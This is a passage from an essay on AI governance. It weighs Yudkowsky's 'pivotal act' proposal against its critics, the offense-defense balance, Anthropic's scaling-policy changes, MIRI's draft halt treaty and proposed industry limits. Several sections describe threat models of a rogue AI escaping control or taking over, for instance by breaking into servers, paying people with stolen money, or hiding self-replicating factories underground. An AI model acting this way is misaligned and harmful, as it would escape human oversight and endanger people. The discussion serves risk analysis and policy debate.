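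In the sequel, Yudkowsky was less dismissive of controls on chips. He thought they might be feasible if few companies could make the chips. He also granted that the great powers might keep an AGI to themselves for seven years if turning it up brought no extra wealth and its danger point was clearly marked, but he expected neither condition to hold. He also worried that better software would reduce the computing power needed. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing power needed for a given task had fallen 44-fold in seven years. At that rate, a system that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 230 seven years later, and governments would have to track much smaller clusters.

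Seven years is still far longer than any lag Yudkowsky named. A measure that only delays the others can be enough if the leader uses the time to align a system that protects the world afterwards. Premise 5 is therefore too strong if it means that weaker measures are useless. Yudkowsky needs to show that they cannot delay the others long enough, which depends on how long alignment takes.

Christiano goes further and calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs can greatly reduce the risk without any single decisive step, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the "free energy", the unclaimed resources and opportunities that a rogue AI would use to grow explosively. He also doubts that one developer will ever have a uniquely powerful AI while the rest of the world remains as it is today. He expects that by the time an AI can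 overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier AIs will have either killed people by more ordinary means or radically advanced research and development. Since 2023, several developers have been at nearly the same level, which fits his view better than it fits a scenario with a lone leader.

Two of his measures work only if the reckless group's leaders adopt the better methods or take the warnings seriously, which Yudkowsky did not expect of Facebook AI Research. Taking up the free energy works without their consent, because it leaves less for their system to seize if it goes wrong.

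### Attack and defence

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act" and prefers to speak of an AI defence system against unaligned AI. Her wording leaves open what form the protection takes, but somebody must still align an AI capable enough to run the system.

Whether defence can replace a pivotal act depends on whether attack or defence is easier. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that a leader needs to strike first only if it cannot realistically defend itself later. If machines that destroy hostile nanotechnology are as easy to build as the hostile kind, Yudkowsky's example no longer supports a pivotal act. But a rogue AI would then look for another form of attack, so defenders need to be strong against every form.

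Steven Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, because attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He does not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or more resilient societies to solve this.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defenders have to obey the law. A security company's AI may have few legal options outside its clients' systems, and a police AI has to wait for a crime on its own territory. A rogue AI can break into servers and pay people with stolen money. Defenders have advantages too, such as public trust and the help of the authorities, but success in a single domain can be enough for the attacker. If a breakthrough in any of five domains would allow a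 takeover, and defenders have an independent 95% chance of holding each, they have only about a 77% chance of holding all five.

The same analysis raises two doubts about Christiano's free energy argument. Law-abiding AIs cannot take the opportunities that crime offers, and a takeover may need very few resources at the start. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how a rogue AI might hide outside the defended economy, build self-replicating factories (underground if necessary), and improve itself there until it had a working weapon. These scenarios are speculative, and *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes only that the balance between offense and defense is uncertain.

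Biology is the clearest case for pessimism, since it strongly favours the attacker at present, according to the same analysis. But a defender can address that weakness by screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing to make vaccines quickly, without shutting down every AI project. Timing is a harder problem, because a leader that has not yet aligned its strongest system cannot safely use it for defence. When the reckless group has a system of similar strength, the defenders will have only weaker AIs to use against it.

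## Who should stop the other projects

Yudkowsky's third premise is that at least one group with an AGI would turn it up to a dangerous level. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said the first three groups might hold back, but predicted that "the 4th party will go for it". He concluded that the leading developer has to stop the others. Several critics accept the premise but reject the conclusion, because they think governments could stop the other projects.

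### Whether careful developers would wait

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to run a system known to be lethal, so the best evidence on premise 3 is what developers promise to do about lesser dangers. Anthropic is a useful case because Yudkowsky named it as a company that might leave an AGI turned down. In September 2023 the company adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards at each new level of capability. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the policy as including a commitment to pause development.

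Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act, but Anthropic (2026) reported that the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Governments had meanwhile come to favour competitiveness and growth. Anthropic added that it might be impossible for any company to provide the later safeguards alone, and cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic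 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gave a fuller account in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the matching security ready by then without a pause, potentially of years, or a comparable sacrifice. He thinks a lone pause on such unclear evidence would look like crying wolf. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain if both held back, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. He does not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, whatever it said.

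The old policy was always a conditional promise. METR, which developed the idea with Karnofsky in 2023, had suggested that developers reserve the right to continue if others rushed ahead. Still, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Yudkowsky, quoted in the discussion of that post, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest faith in the policy.

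This makes premise 3 look stronger than it did in 2021. Yudkowsky expected a reckless group to appear after two or three careful ones, but Anthropic, a careful group, declines to promise that it will wait while others go ahead. Still, Karnofsky would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. Several groups might therefore stop together if each could see that the others had stopped, but a single group known to be going ahead could lead them all to resume. Someone would have to get every group to stop, and it need not be the leading developer.

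### Critch's case against acting alone

Andrew Critch, the researcher who had prompted Yudkowsky's preface about cooperation, wrote two essays on this in 2022. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group builds a safe AGI and other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually. But he would say that the world, and not the first group as in the usual argument, allows the other projects to continue.

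Critch argues that this does not mean the first group should use its AGI to destroy other people's hardware. Long before it has an AGI, a developer will probably have other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can then help to regulate everyone. Critch thinks humanity should have ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that disable a data centre where an AI has escaped control, but he objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to use them.

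His main reason is that the intention does harm years before anyone can act on it. A company with such a plan has to hire people willing to attack other companies' property. As staff changed jobs, other developers would hear of the plan, fear for their safety and hurry to build AGI first. An employee who thinks the greater good justifies sabotage might also act against the company. And if the company did build a powerful system, the team would be under pressure to use it quickly, before a rival could prevent them.

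The second essay proposes replacing the pivotal act with a "pivotal process", in which many institutions bring about the same protection in steps. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and various states installed them on their own territory. Critch thinks the process is safer because it does not change the whole world at once, and more practical because it would cause less alarm, though he does not predict that it will succeed.

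### The replies

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the world had still not banned gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous, despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. He argued that this should be an easier case than AI, because people know what a plague looks like and there is no giant economic incentive to continue. He also complained that Critch listed the downsides of planning a unilateral act without comparing them with the difficulty of getting every major government to agree. He thought planning to act alone raises the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react.

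Anthropic's experience with its thresholds gives Wentworth some support, because the company tried to use evidence of capability to prompt wider action and reported that this mostly failed. But the failure of the alternative is not enough to support an estimate of several orders of magnitude. Another commenter asked what a team would do after melting the GPUs, since every government would treat it as an enemy and countries would rebuild the chip factories. The commenter argued that the team would need an AI able to defeat the world's armies, and would probably have to govern afterwards. A defender of pivotal acts conceded that melting the GPUs would not be enough unless something also prevented people from making new ones.

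The comparison also has to include the chance that the leader's system is aligned. Suppose, for illustration, that a team with an aligned and sufficiently powerful AI would succeed half the time, and that it has a 10 per cent chance of aligning such an AI before others catch up. The plan then has a 5 per cent chance of working, no better than a treaty with the same chance. If the plan frightens rivals into hurrying, and this cuts the chance of alignment to 6 per cent, the plan's chance of working falls to 3 per cent. Yudkowsky is very pessimistic about alignment, so on his own view the chance of aligning the AI in time should be small, which weakens the case for relying on the leader.

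In his own reply to Critch about the immune system, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters and monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He said that he used the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague. This is a fair criticism of Critch's example. Critch's point about who acts still holds where governments consent, since people already accept that a state may enforce rules on its own territory. But Critch has not shown how his process would avoid coercing a country that refuses to take part.

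Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but did not want people to shun pivotal acts. He argued that even someone who thinks an act will probably be unnecessary might give it a 10 per cent chance of being needed, and in that case the world will be worse off if nobody has felt free to think it through. He also worried that every extra step and participant adds delay and another way to fail. Caution can be dangerous too. American regulators' early restrictions on Covid-19 testing reduced the harm from bad tests, but the resulting lack of testing did much more harm.

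Bensinger's argument is a strong defence of open discussion. It is a weaker answer to Critch's worry about developers, because a researcher who analyses a pivotal act in public frightens rivals much less than a company preparing one.

### Power over every state

Paul Christiano objects to how much power Yudkowsky's plan would give one laboratory. Many of the pivotal acts Yudkowsky discusses would give it a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to impose its will on all rivals, including states. The plan is for the laboratory to use this power for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard a covert takeover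 would be and how forcefully governments would respond.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, accepts part of this. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he said that whoever could steer a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that this worried him separately from the risk of extinction. Any government would find it hard to rely on a promise to use that advantage only against AI projects.

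Christiano concludes that ordinary policy is the better option, though he is not optimistic about it. He thinks that stopping people from building powerful AI would take international coordination of a kind that often fails even when the danger is obvious, and Covid-19 lowered his confidence that humanity rises to such challenges. But he still thinks the chance of success through policy is much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival. He argues that preferring the laboratory's route would require extreme confidence about how governments behave, and that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to know enough about government to justify it.

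### A technical problem or a coordination problem

Early in the 2021 chat, a participant asked Yudkowsky whether the outlook was grim mainly for technical or for social reasons. He said technical, because even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not prevent somebody else from building AGI. The participant said this sounded like a coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build it. Yudkowsky replied that he had not been considering a "collective telepathic hivemind". He said he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computer industry and made its powerful computers in one hidden base, "but Earth was never going to go down that route". He said the problem was technical given any plausible level of coordination.

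The two of them agreed that a worldwide agreement to stop would remove the urgency of alignment, and that aligning a sufficiently powerful AI in time would make such an agreement unnecessary. Yudkowsky called the problem technical because he had already ruled out the agreement. He was just as doubtful that public pressure could bring one about. When a participant mentioned that public opposition had slowed the genetic manipulation of humans, he answered that the opposition had blocked good uses along with bad ones and driven the science into other countries.

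### How Yudkowsky came to advocate a halt

By March 2023, Yudkowsky was publicly calling for a worldwide halt, which he had earlier ruled out. Other researchers had just called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. His *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), written for *Time*, demanded an indefinite moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power allowed for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the participating states should be willing to destroy it by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war. He later explained that he had not meant anyone should use nuclear weapons first.

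Readers asked how this would apply to countries that never signed. Yudkowsky later agreed that most international agreements bind only their signatories. One reader pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that neither country had nuclear weapons, and that a strike on a nuclear power would be much more dangerous.

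One reason the essay gives for his change of emphasis is that friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the danger, often said that perhaps nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope". MIRI changed its emphasis in a similar way. In January 2024 it explained that it had until recently placed much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI. Since then its hope of a technical solution in time had fallen, and the public and policymakers had proved more receptive than it expected. Until governments were willing to impose a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later.

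MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called the new hope relative. The January update had described policy work as very unlikely to succeed, though less unlikely than any other plan MIRI knew of. In a later online exchange, Yudkowsky said that he was not very optimistic about policy and that "There is just nothing else left."

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They included *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* in its online supplement, partly because members of Congress kept asking for concrete proposals. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

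### What a halt would involve

The draft is an agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join. It limits the number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, that a training run can use. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors would monitor runs above 10^22 operations, and states would ban runs above 10^24. That ceiling is low, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times as many operations by 2025. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site.

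If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would need around five years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use at first. But if better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in six months. So the draft also restricts research that would greatly raise AI capabilities or cut the computing power they require, and research into better AI chips.

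MIRI's plan is meant to bring about the one exception in point 4 of "AGI Ruin", a complete worldwide halt in hardware and software progress. Yudkowsky can therefore support it without giving up his views on how fast others catch up, whether they will be reckless or how long alignment takes. He did give up his certainty that no such agreement was worth attempting. In 2021, that certainty had left a pivotal act by the leader as the only option.

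The draft would lengthen the delay, perhaps by decades if it held, but it would not produce the complete halt that point 4 describes. It permits smaller training runs and narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, researchers could have ideas in secret, and a state could leave with a year's notice. According to MIRI's 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares think that people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment at all, and that the world should use the delay to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the smarter people who result.

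States would also take over the forceful part of the plan. Signatories with credible evidence that someone was building a superintelligence could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities. This is close to Critch's position that humanity should have the means to shut down dangerous projects, but that AI companies should not plan the shutdowns. MIRI now describes the race as a coordination problem, a description Yudkowsky resisted in 2021. Karnofsky still disagrees with that description because he does not think the companies closest behind the leader want to coordinate.

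The most common objection is that governments lack the will. MIRI answers that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis or a surge of public support changes that. Nobody knows whether such a crisis would come early enough. In the meantime, MIRI proposes smaller steps, such as governments notifying each other of major training runs.

### Deterrence without agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that rival states could restrain one another without first signing a treaty. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear being dominated and would sabotage the project, first by covert means or cyberattack and if necessary by bombing the data centres. Since each state would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence.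 They also proposed controls to keep advanced chips and trained models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Wang later became head of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, so such a system would have to deter him too.

On this view, the leader cannot count on being left alone long enough to perform a pivotal act, because preparing for one would provoke an attack. Under the proposal, the fear that Christiano describes also becomes a reason for restraint.

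However, deterrence works only if everyone believes in the threat. Each state would have to recognise that superintelligence was near, and believe that its rivals had recognised this too and would risk a war to stop it. North Korea correctly guessed that nobody would risk a war to stop it from building nuclear weapons, and a nuclear test is much easier to recognise than the approach of superintelligence. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months at a time. MIRI's governance researchers have examined a world that relies on threats of sabotage and consider its risk of catastrophe unacceptable.

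### Limits that developers propose

In late November 2026, the leading companies began to discuss restraining themselves jointly. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity as the common measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

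A week later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could rise as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training Anthropic's next model, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In future, the company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic chose to wait weeks rather than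 years, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause.

A company could easily get round an agreement that limits only perplexity. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks and can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

A better measure would still not solve the problem of companies that do not sign. Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model is three months behind the closed models, near the short end of the lags measured in 2026. If its developers kept up their pace, a six-week pause by every closed developer would use up nearly half of the closed models' lead, and a pause of more than about three months would put the open-weight model ahead. Voluntary limits among the American leaders could therefore give them some weeks for safety work, but a longer pause would require the Chinese developers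 to join or their government to make them.
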